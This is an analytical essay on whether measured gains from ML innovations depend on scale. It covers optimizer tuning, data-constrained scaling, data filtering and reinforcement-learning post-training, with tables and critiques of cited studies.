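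The evidence at larger sizes comes from diffusion transformers, which generate images or video. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon improved a standard quality measure by 13% to 19% over AdamW in models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, which partly or fully offset this advantage when both optimizers ran for the same amount of time.

"Scale" can also mean either model size or the amount of data per parameter. Wen and colleagues found that the gains from the optimizers Muon and SOAP shrink as models grow but rise with more data per parameter. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore lower the measured gain if it goes into parameters or raise it if it goes into data.

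A version of Muon that works in small models may need changes in large ones. Muon relies on an approximate matrix calculation, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* finds that the usual approximation would become too inaccurate for some late layers at frontier scale. More iterations or better coefficients would fix this, but a developer who kept the small-scale version could wrongly conclude that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale.

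Theoretical work hasn't settled whether an optimizer can change the slope. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measured an exponent of 0.31 for one advanced optimizer and 0.12 for plain gradient descent in a simplified model of neural networks. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) found the same exponent, one third, for seven tuned optimizers. Ramani and Jain varied model size, while the other study varied the amount of data, so both results could hold.

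### How poor tuning can reverse a trend

A badly tuned baseline can even reverse the trend. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compares ordinary Muon with a variant that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls, using mixture-of-experts models with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. The table gives the variant's lead in bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

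| Active parameters | Lead with shared settings | Lead after separate tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the Muon variant was 1.52 times as efficient as ordinary Muon at the smallest model size. A fuller search of settings at that size reduced its lead to 0.0026 bits per byte, which made it only 1.03 times as efficient. The shared settings hurt ordinary Muon most in small models, so they make the variant's advantage appear to shrink with model size, even though it grows when both are tuned.

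The growth after tuning is weak evidence of scale dependence because, at the two larger sizes, Xin trained only one model per setting, and several of the estimated best settings lay outside the range tested. The effect of poor tuning is much larger and clearer.

A small tuning budget can also disadvantage the newer method. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), limiting the number of settings tried hurt Muon more than AdamW. Giving both methods the same small number of trials therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

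### Sorting innovations with two small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, try to sort innovations by whether their effects depend on scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if its effects don't depend on scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute.

They class the transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory. Their compute-independent group includes layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to run ordinary attention on graphics processors.

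The classification relies mostly on earlier papers and on arguments about how each technique works. For example, the estimate that the transformer is 20 to 50 times as efficient comes from the training compute reported for translation in the original transformer paper. Multi-query attention is in the compute-dependent group mainly because it makes finished models faster to run, which doesn't reduce training compute.

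To check the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They measured each variant's gain by how many steps it needed to reach the plain model's final loss.

| Technique | Class | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
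| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| All three independent techniques | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

These experiments can't support the classification. The two model sizes differ by only about 2.2 times in compute, and the tests include neither the transformer's advantage over older networks nor mixture of experts. The gains classified as independent of scale also changed with size. If the gain from rotary encoding kept falling at the measured rate, it would be about 0.5 at ten times the larger model's compute, which means the technique would double the compute needed for training, yet many much larger models use it.

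FlashAttention gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements. It performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so its true gain in FLOP is 1x, meaning no improvement, but the gain measured on the smaller model was 1.06x.

Two results also conflict with the paper's definition of the gain. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both below the plain model's best of 3.542. Both must therefore have matched the plain model's final loss within 50,000 steps, so their gains should be at least 1, not the reported 0.93 and 0.96. The transformer probably belongs in the compute-dependent group, but the evidence comes from the LSTM comparison.

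### What small-scale screening misses

Large laboratories test ideas at increasing scales. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing how researchers select ideas that work at small scale, try them at medium scale and then take them into larger experiments. This process catches ideas that look good in small runs but fail in large ones, a problem that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team has also pointed out. It doesn't catch ideas that would work only at large scale, because an idea that fails the small test rarely gets a larger one.

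Suppose that one method has a gain of 0.8 at 10^19 FLOP and that its gain grows by half with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 6 at 10^24 FLOP. Another method starts at 1.3 and loses 10% with each tenfold increase, so its gain falls to about 0.8 over the same range. A laboratory that tests both at 10^19 FLOP rejects the first method and keeps the second. After larger tests, it drops the second too.

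Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering scale-dependent methods as well as from using them. It is hard to tell how often this has happened. In their results, the transformer overtakes the LSTM at only about 10^13 FLOP, so even a tiny test would have shown its advantage. But the Chinchilla rule has no advantage over Kaplan's at 10^19 FLOP, so a test at that scale would have given researchers no reason to switch.

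*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a third of what RMSNorm took, although RMSNorm was a much smaller improvement. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, and about half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2.

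The totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. They may still exceed what was necessary, since researchers under a cap would have used compute more sparingly. The main problem for judging scale dependence is that Barnett could list only innovations that researchers had found and leading developers had adopted, which excludes ideas that failed a small test or that nobody had enough compute to test. The finding that half of the innovations would fit under the cap also counts each one equally, regardless of the size of its gain.

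Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), while the compute frontier grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If both trends continue, the gap between published experiments and the frontier will widen tenfold about every five years, so researchers will have to extrapolate further.

### A procedure for testing scale dependence

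A useful test compares two methods at three or more levels of compute, because a straight line fits any two measured gains, so two levels can't show whether the trend bends. The levels should be at least a factor of ten apart.

At each level, researchers should tune the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and other settings separately for each method. If the best value is at the edge of the range they tried, they need to widen the range. They should compare finished runs, because Wen and colleagues found that rankings can change as the learning rate falls near the end of training. Repeating runs with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

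The simplest fit is a straight line for the logarithm of the gain:

ln G = a + b·log₁₀ C

G is the compute-equivalent gain at budget C, a sets the gain's level, and b sets how fast it changes with C. If b is zero, the gain is the same at every budget.

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) warns that fitting a full scaling law separately to each optimizer gives unreliable results. It recommends using the same exponents for all optimizers and giving each one its own multipliers on the effective number of parameters and tokens. This is more stable, but it assumes that the slope is the same for every optimizer, so the fit can't test whether the slope changes.

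The fit also needs a confidence interval. Suppose the three levels are a factor of 10 apart and each measured gain has a standard error of 10%. Even if the true trend is a straight line, the 95% interval for the gain at 10,000 times the highest budget extends by a factor of 2 in each direction, which is more than Muon's advantage over AdamW in most of these studies. With levels a factor of 100 apart, the interval shrinks to a factor of about 1.5 in each direction.

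Researchers should then predict the result of a larger run, record the prediction with its interval, and train both methods at that size. They usually have to extrapolate the settings for this run, which adds error. Xin fitted a rule for the settings to the two smallest models. At the third size, using the rule raised the two methods' losses by 0.0014 and 0.0020 bits per byte, while the variant led by only 0.0051. Wen and colleagues repeated their full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and found that the loss with their extrapolated settings was within 0.003 nats of the best, but they describe no such check for Muon.

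*Puro-2B* (2026) estimates from a series of training runs that a modified version of Muon is 1.19 times as efficient as ordinary Muon. This implies a 16% saving on a larger run of 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP, but only if the gain stays the same at that scale, as the paper acknowledges. Training a matching model with ordinary Muon at that scale would test the assumption directly.

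## How scarce or fixed data distorts measured progress

The scaling curves behind most estimates assume that a developer with more compute can also find more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with four times the compute needs about twice as many tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. Once suitable text runs out, extra compute can only go into repeating it or into a larger model, and both help less than fresh text would. This limit, which researchers with small datasets have faced for decades, affects which methods look like progress.

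### What repeated text is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs (passes through the data). Repeating the data a few times barely raised the loss. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens for one epoch.

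After that, returns diminish quickly. The researchers fitted a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs on the same text are equivalent to 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 are equivalent to about 10.5. No amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16 epochs of fresh text. Even so, the formula is optimistic, because it can't represent a rise in loss from too much repetition. This happened in some runs when the models overfitted, or memorised their training text at the expense of predicting new text.

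This ceiling can make a scale-independent improvement look scale-dependent. Suppose a new method learns twice as much from every token, repeated or not. With unlimited text, it halves the compute needed at every scale. But if the dataset and model size are fixed, the old method can match it only by making more passes over the data.

| Epochs with the new method | Epochs the old method needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
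|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 26 | 3.3 |
| 16 | No number is enough | Undefined |

The new method is equally good in every row. The gain grows only because the old method is running out of text, and beyond about ten epochs the old method can't match the new one at all. A researcher who increased the compute budget without enlarging the dataset would wrongly conclude that the new method works better at scale.

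### Methods that prevent memorisation

Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual value for the largest models. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Ensembling, or training several models separately and averaging their predictions, reduced loss further. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

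The advantage of that ensemble is infinite when expressed as a compute-equivalent gain but finite when measured in data. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best combination of methods needs 5.17 times less text than the standard recipe, and their fits at larger token counts suggest that this reduction persists. In a separate test on mathematical web text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

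These results are useful to a developer who has run out of text, but they don't show how much compute the same methods would save a developer with plenty of text, whose models have little opportunity to memorise anything. The estimated limits also come from curves fitted to only a few model sizes.

### The old benchmarks as data-limited tests

The long historical series in language modelling relies on three datasets that are tiny by current standards. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced the two WikiText datasets and lists the sizes of all three. The last column applies the usual recommendation of 20 tokens per parameter.

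| Dataset | Training tokens | Model size for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 929,590 | 46,000 parameters |
| WikiText-2 | 2,088,628 | 104,000 parameters |
| WikiText-103 | 103,227,021 | 5.2 million parameters |

Penn Treebank has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so a model of the recommended size would have fewer than five parameters per word. Any useful model is far too large for the data by this standard. Researchers therefore made many passes over the data and relied on regularisation (methods that prevent overfitting). Merity and colleagues credit several forms of dropout with preventing overfitting in LSTMs.

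The smallest dataset that Muennighoff and colleagues used had 100 million tokens, about the size of WikiText-103. The best run on it used roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the most compute-efficient single-pass run, and reached less than half that run's loss. Much of the improvement on a benchmark like WikiText-103 can therefore come from learning more from the same text.

Methods developed for such conditions can be harmful elsewhere. In the LSTM experiment, dropout raised a small model's loss on web text from 5.9 to 6.5, even after Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each version. The reducible loss rises from 4.0 to 4.6, which on their fitted LSTM curve is equivalent to a compute factor of

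(4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067) ≈ 8

The factor is rough because it comes from one small model, but it means a standard technique for training on Penn Treebank could waste most of the compute in a run on web text.

Ho and colleagues' formula uses constant yearly multipliers and counts any unexplained fall in loss as progress. If researchers learned to regularise better between 2012 and 2017, the fitted rate includes that improvement, even if it wouldn't have saved compute on web text. Ho and colleagues got broadly the same core results when they varied how they treated multiple epochs, so repeated data probably doesn't account for the whole estimate. But their check doesn't show how useful the same methods would have been with plentiful data.

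Small benchmarks can also hide progress. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, when the amount of training text is fixed, extra parameters lose their value even faster than extra epochs. If an architecture's advantage appears mainly in large models, training on a million words is unlikely to reveal it. The old benchmarks may therefore overstate the gains from regularisation and understate those from the transformer, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

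### Data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025

Comparing progress in data with progress in algorithms requires varying both. Gundlach and colleagues cite a small-scale experiment from September 2026 that did this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included changes to the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, normalisation and position encoding. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens from pages popular on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of text selected by a trained classifier.

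The experimenters trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. All runs used the same tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. They couldn't compare losses across corpora, so they scored the finished models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

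At 10^19 FLOP, the gain from better data was 12.0 times and the gain from better model recipes was 3.7 times.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 |
| Corpus | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0 |
| Both together, measured | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | about 15 |
| Both together, if independent | 1.87 | | 44 |

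#### Whether the two gains are independent

The experimenters trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so they concluded that the gains from recipes and corpora are mostly independent of each other.

However, independent gains in compute should multiply, which here would give a joint gain of 44 (12.0 × 3.7). The joint yearly rate compounds to only about 15 over six years, or 20 at the top of its range.

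A high share of explained variance doesn't rule out an overlap of this size. The four gains are 1 for the 2019 combination, 3.7 for changing only the recipe, 12 for changing only the corpus, and 15 for changing both. Adding separate recipe and corpus effects explains 94% of the variance in the logarithms of these gains, although the joint gain is only a third of the product of the two individual gains. In addition, the 88% figure is for benchmark scores, which needn't rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and each of the 49 combinations was trained only once.

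The overlap makes it hard to divide the gain between the corpus and the recipe. Changing the corpus first gives a factor of 12, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives a factor of 3.7, and the new corpus then multiplies that by about 4. On a logarithmic scale, the recipe's share of the joint gain is 8% in the first order and 48% in the second. Data accounts for more of the gain in either order, but the headline claim that it contributed 3.24 times as much as models isn't a stable description of the joint gain.

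Part of the overlap may come from scale dependence. The experiment fixes the old combination's compute budget and measures how little compute the new one needs to match its score. If the gains multiplied, the 2025 combination would match a 10^19 FLOP run with about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. Both kinds of improvement may help less in a run that small, and multiple-choice scores at that scale may be close to guessing. The published results don't separate these explanations.

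#### How the gains might change with scale

The experimenters expect the gains from better data to shrink in larger models. Useless text takes up capacity that a small model needs for valuable text, but a large model has room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run then has to repeat dozens of times. This problem is worse at the frontier, where developers train smaller models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

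They expect model improvements to matter more at scale, because much of the work on architectures has made large runs possible. As models and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out and training can become too slow. Mixtures of experts, sparse attention, faster attention software and changes to normalisation all address such problems, which barely arise at 10^19 FLOP. Some of these techniques save time or memory but not arithmetic, so their benefits would not show up in a count of FLOP at any scale.

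The choice of reference corpus complicates the prediction about data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 7 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP needs about 370 billion, or 41 passes through OpenWebText. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating that corpus could never make it worth more than about 144 billion fresh tokens. Measured against OpenWebText, the gain from newer data could therefore rise with scale because the old corpus runs out, while the gain from filtering a huge web crawl could shrink.

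The result also depends on the test. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, although it is larger and more varied. It includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, and the experimenters suggest that little of this material helps with such questions. A coding test would probably have ranked the two datasets differently.

Their joint rate of 1.57 times a year is well below the roughly threefold yearly rate estimated by Ho and colleagues. The small scale may explain some of the difference. The study also left out better tokenizers, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and the experimenters warn that, because tuning was limited, the ranges understate the uncertainty in the gains from model recipes.

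### When filtering stops helping

The evidence for filtering usually comes from experiments in which text is plentiful. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens, chosen either at random from three web datasets or by a new filter. The filtered text gave better results on eight benchmarks. Both sets of models trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison did not reflect the filter's main drawback, which is that it throws text away.

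A survey of web corpora cited by Gundlach and colleagues includes a claimed tenfold gain in efficiency for its strictly filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Most older web datasets, however, were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested data filtering with a fixed supply of raw text. They drew random samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared training on each sample with training on filtered versions of it. For a sample of 670 million tokens, they tried five filters and trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, varying the number of passes over the data.

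| Text used | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| No filter | 100% |
| Pages with enough common English words | 50.4% |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (several filters combined) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Loss was measured on three separate collections of cleaner text, so the results are comparable across filters. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, when the largest model reached a loss of 3.37. The advantage appeared only in models with at least 330 million parameters, and only after enough training. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with most of the filtered versions.

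The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens. To make the comparison fairer, Mohri and colleagues raised this to 100 million, and the unfiltered sample still did better. They also added junk to the raw text, including documents with their words in random order. These documents hurt small models but eventually helped larger ones, perhaps because shuffled text still shows which words occur together.

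The gain from filtering thus shrinks as compute grows and eventually reverses. The point of reversal also depends on how much raw text is available. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. With a sample 15 times as large, the reversal therefore took about 150 times as much compute.

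Mohri and colleagues extrapolate this relation to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pre-training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 times less. Two ways of fitting the data give similar answers, but the largest sample they tested was 24,000 times smaller than the full archive. The samples also contained fewer duplicates than the archive, and the experiments did not cover mixture-of-experts models or synthetic data.

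If the extrapolation is roughly right, filtering still saves compute at today's frontier, but probably less than it does at 10^19 FLOP. The best filter should also become less strict as compute grows. Muennighoff and colleagues found something similar at an intermediate scale, with models of 4.2 billion parameters and 84 billion training tokens. Keeping only the quarter of the text that a Wikipedia-trained model found most predictable helped, even though the models then saw it almost twice, but removing near-duplicate text and repeating the remainder four times didn't help. They recommend reserving filters for noisy datasets and adding computer code when text is scarce.

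### How much algorithmic progress is really data progress

One practitioner argues from experience that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. In this view, few recent algorithmic changes have had a large effect on their own, and even the rise of reinforcement learning depended heavily on suitable tasks and examples.

The main example is Qwen3. Its architecture and training are nearly the same as Llama 2's, but it performs far better on benchmarks. It was trained on more text, and that text is much closer to what the benchmarks test, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and knowledge questions. Laboratories also pay specialists to write problems and worked answers. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such material, each have annual revenue of around $1 billion. Llama 2 might still know more about things the benchmarks don't test, such as obscure forum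 posts from 2008.

The argument is plausible, but the example doesn't isolate data quality. Qwen3 also trained on more text, which takes more compute, and developers fine-tune models after pre-training. The practitioner acknowledges that the case lacks detailed evidence and proposes an experiment that combines old and new architectures with old and new data. The experiment of September 2026 is a small version of that one, and its result supports the claim for pre-training up to 10^19 FLOP. The result can't establish whether the claim holds for frontier models, where the value of filtering and of architectural changes may be quite different.

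#### Why loss on one corpus can't settle it

The LSTM experiment leaves only a factor of 6.5 of the progress estimated by Ho and colleagues unexplained. That factor could be read as an upper limit on the contribution of data, which would seem to contradict this argument.

All the experiment's models share one corpus, so it would give the same result whether training data had improved tenfold since 2012 or not at all. The estimate by Ho and colleagues comes from losses on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank. Those losses are lower when the training text resembles those collections, but they may not reflect a large improvement in mathematics or coding. Subtracting one loss-based estimate from the other therefore can't measure how much improvements in data have raised benchmark scores.

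Even when researchers test every model on the same separate text, as Mohri and colleagues did, the measured progress depends on which text they use, just as benchmark results depend on the questions. A corpus full of practice problems may look like a large advance on a mathematics test and no advance on a sample of news articles.

### What each kind of experiment overstates and hides

The table includes the mixture-of-experts studies that gave models of every size the same number of tokens.

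| Experimental set-up | Progress it tends to overstate | Progress it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Many passes through a small corpus, such as Penn Treebank | Dropout and other regularisation | Methods that need large models or plentiful text; better training data |
| Fixed text and unlimited compute (Kim and colleagues) | Compute savings from strong weight decay and ensembles | Methods that make a single pass through fresh text cheaper |
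| One web corpus, scored by loss (Gundlach and colleagues) | The share of all progress that comes from algorithms | All gains from better training data |
| Old and new corpora in small runs, scored on easy benchmarks | Strict filtering; text that resembles the test questions | Methods that keep large runs stable or fast |
| Equal numbers of filtered and random tokens (*TBDFiltering*) | Filtering when text is scarce | The value of the discarded text |
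| A fixed sample of raw text and abundant compute (Mohri and colleagues) | Keeping all available text | Compute savings from filtering at ordinary budgets |
| The same token count for every model size | Gains in small models, which get ample text | Gains in large models, which get too little |
| Released models compared on popular benchmarks | Algorithms, if they get the credit for better data | Abilities that the benchmarks don't test |

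## Whether gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training depend on scale

Pre-training experiments such as the LSTM comparison leave out post-training, which has driven much of the recent improvement in AI systems. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has probably produced the largest single jump in performance in the last few years.

In this kind of training, the model receives a problem with a known answer, often in mathematics or programming, and writes several attempts, each with its reasoning. A program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, the weight of an attempt depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

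Developers usually combine reinforcement learning with other training steps in the models they release. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that first learned from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on selected answers and other data, and trained with reinforcement learning again. Comparing the finished model with its base therefore measures the combined effect of all four steps.

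Pre-training loss doesn't reflect these gains because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, while reinforcement learning changes what the model writes when solving a problem. A model could go from solving 10% of a set of competition problems to solving 50% without getting better at predicting a news article. Researchers therefore measure the pass rate, the share of problems the model solves. It can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off eventually.

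### Ceilings and speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, the pass rate that unlimited training would approach. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly on mathematics problems and an 8-billion-parameter model.

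| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger base model | Higher ceiling |
| Sending updated parameters to the answer-writing processors at once | Faster approach to a similar ceiling |
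| Different ways of scaling the rewards | Little difference |

How much a single choice affects the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reverted them one at a time, most variants reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one.

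How a recipe's gain depends on scale varies with which of the curve's three parameters it changes. A recipe that only lowers C_mid saves the same factor of compute at every pass rate, so its gain doesn't depend on scale, whereas the gain from only raising B grows with compute. In the combined recipe, B was 2.01 with the CISPO loss and 1.77 with DAPO. If the ceilings and midpoints were equal, CISPO's gain over DAPO would grow about 1.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

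A higher ceiling has a much stronger effect. Suppose two recipes have ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61, but the same starting pass rate of 0.20, the same midpoint and the same B of 2.

| Better recipe's compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Its pass rate | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 1.8 | 0.51 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.53 | Undefined |

With four times as much compute, the gain goes from 1.2 to undefined, because the older recipe can never reach 0.53. Small tests can also lead researchers to pick the wrong recipe, since small batches and short answers look better early in training.

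The method that sends out updated parameters immediately is faster largely because it reduces the time processors sit idle. That saves GPU-hours, but much of the benefit would not show up in a count of arithmetic operations.

Ceilings are hard to estimate from short runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, note that the curve flattens only after very long training, so they fit a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both kinds of curve predict mathematics results well up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but are less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also tested a twofold extrapolation in their longest run, fitting a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and checking it at 100,000. These results do not support extrapolation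 over several orders of magnitude.

### Larger and better-trained base models

The results so far concern the compute used for reinforcement learning itself. Most estimates of software progress count mainly pre-training compute, so the more important question for them is whether reinforcement learning produces larger gains in bigger or better-trained base models.

Khatri and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts base model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the performance of an 8-billion-parameter dense one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and had a much higher performance ceiling. But the two models differ in architecture as well as size.

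Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, provide a longer series. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems and measured the failure rate, which is 1 minus the pass rate. For each model, it fell roughly as a power of compute. The exponent k grew with the number of parameters N:

k = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

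In the fit for base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion. With these values, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute cuts failures by about 1% in the smallest model, 10% at 7 billion parameters, 20% at 32 billion and 23% at 72 billion, so the advantage of size levels off. Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same formula with lower exponents.

Part of this pattern comes from the choice of measure. A weak model that doubles its pass rate from 3% to 6% cuts its failures by only 3%, while a stronger one that goes from 30% to 60% cuts them by 43%. Measured by failures, small models will appear to improve more slowly even if their pass rates rise by the same proportion.

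The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, but scores on programming and science questions barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Shen and colleagues varied pre-training directly, using chess because it is cheap to study. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move analysis, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, models with lower pre-training loss reached higher pass rates for the same reinforcement-learning compute. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The points gained per tenfold increase in compute rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84.

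A smaller experiment on text showed the same pattern. Shen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to copies of a single 1-billion-parameter model, saved at 14 stages of pre-training on mathematical text, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Copies with more pre-training improved faster and reached higher scores. Model size was constant, so it can't explain the difference.

These results suggest that gains depend on scale, but they come from small models and vary with the difficulty of the test. The chess slopes come from puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the strongest models approached the maximum score and their slopes flattened. A test that is too easy can therefore make reinforcement learning look less useful for better models, while one that is too hard for weaker models can exaggerate how much more it helps better ones.

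The measured gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how many tries a model gets. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that the chess models solved on a single try. The share solved at least once in 16 tries barely changed in the larger models, and more pre-training often raised it further than more reinforcement learning did. An analyst who allowed 16 tries would therefore find almost no gain from reinforcement learning in those models to convert into an equivalent amount of compute.

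### Why a model may need some success first

Forethought argues that reinforcement learning should work very poorly, or not at all, below a certain scale, because training can reinforce success only if the model sometimes succeeds. It also cites findings that small models level off at much lower performance than larger ones.

A modest improvement in the base model can turn a nearly useless set of training problems into a useful one. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem, as in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of problems produce any success to learn from. The share rises to 15% if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and to 81% if it succeeds once in ten.

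But developers can get around the threshold by starting with easier problems or by first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, as DeepSeek did. Reinforcement learning can also find rare successes. On hard chess puzzles, it sometimes raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, though it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

The threshold therefore depends on what the base model can do, and compute is only one way to improve that. A smaller model might reach the threshold with better pre-training data. Epoch AI thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, but that may be due as much to the text GPT-2 learned from as to its size.

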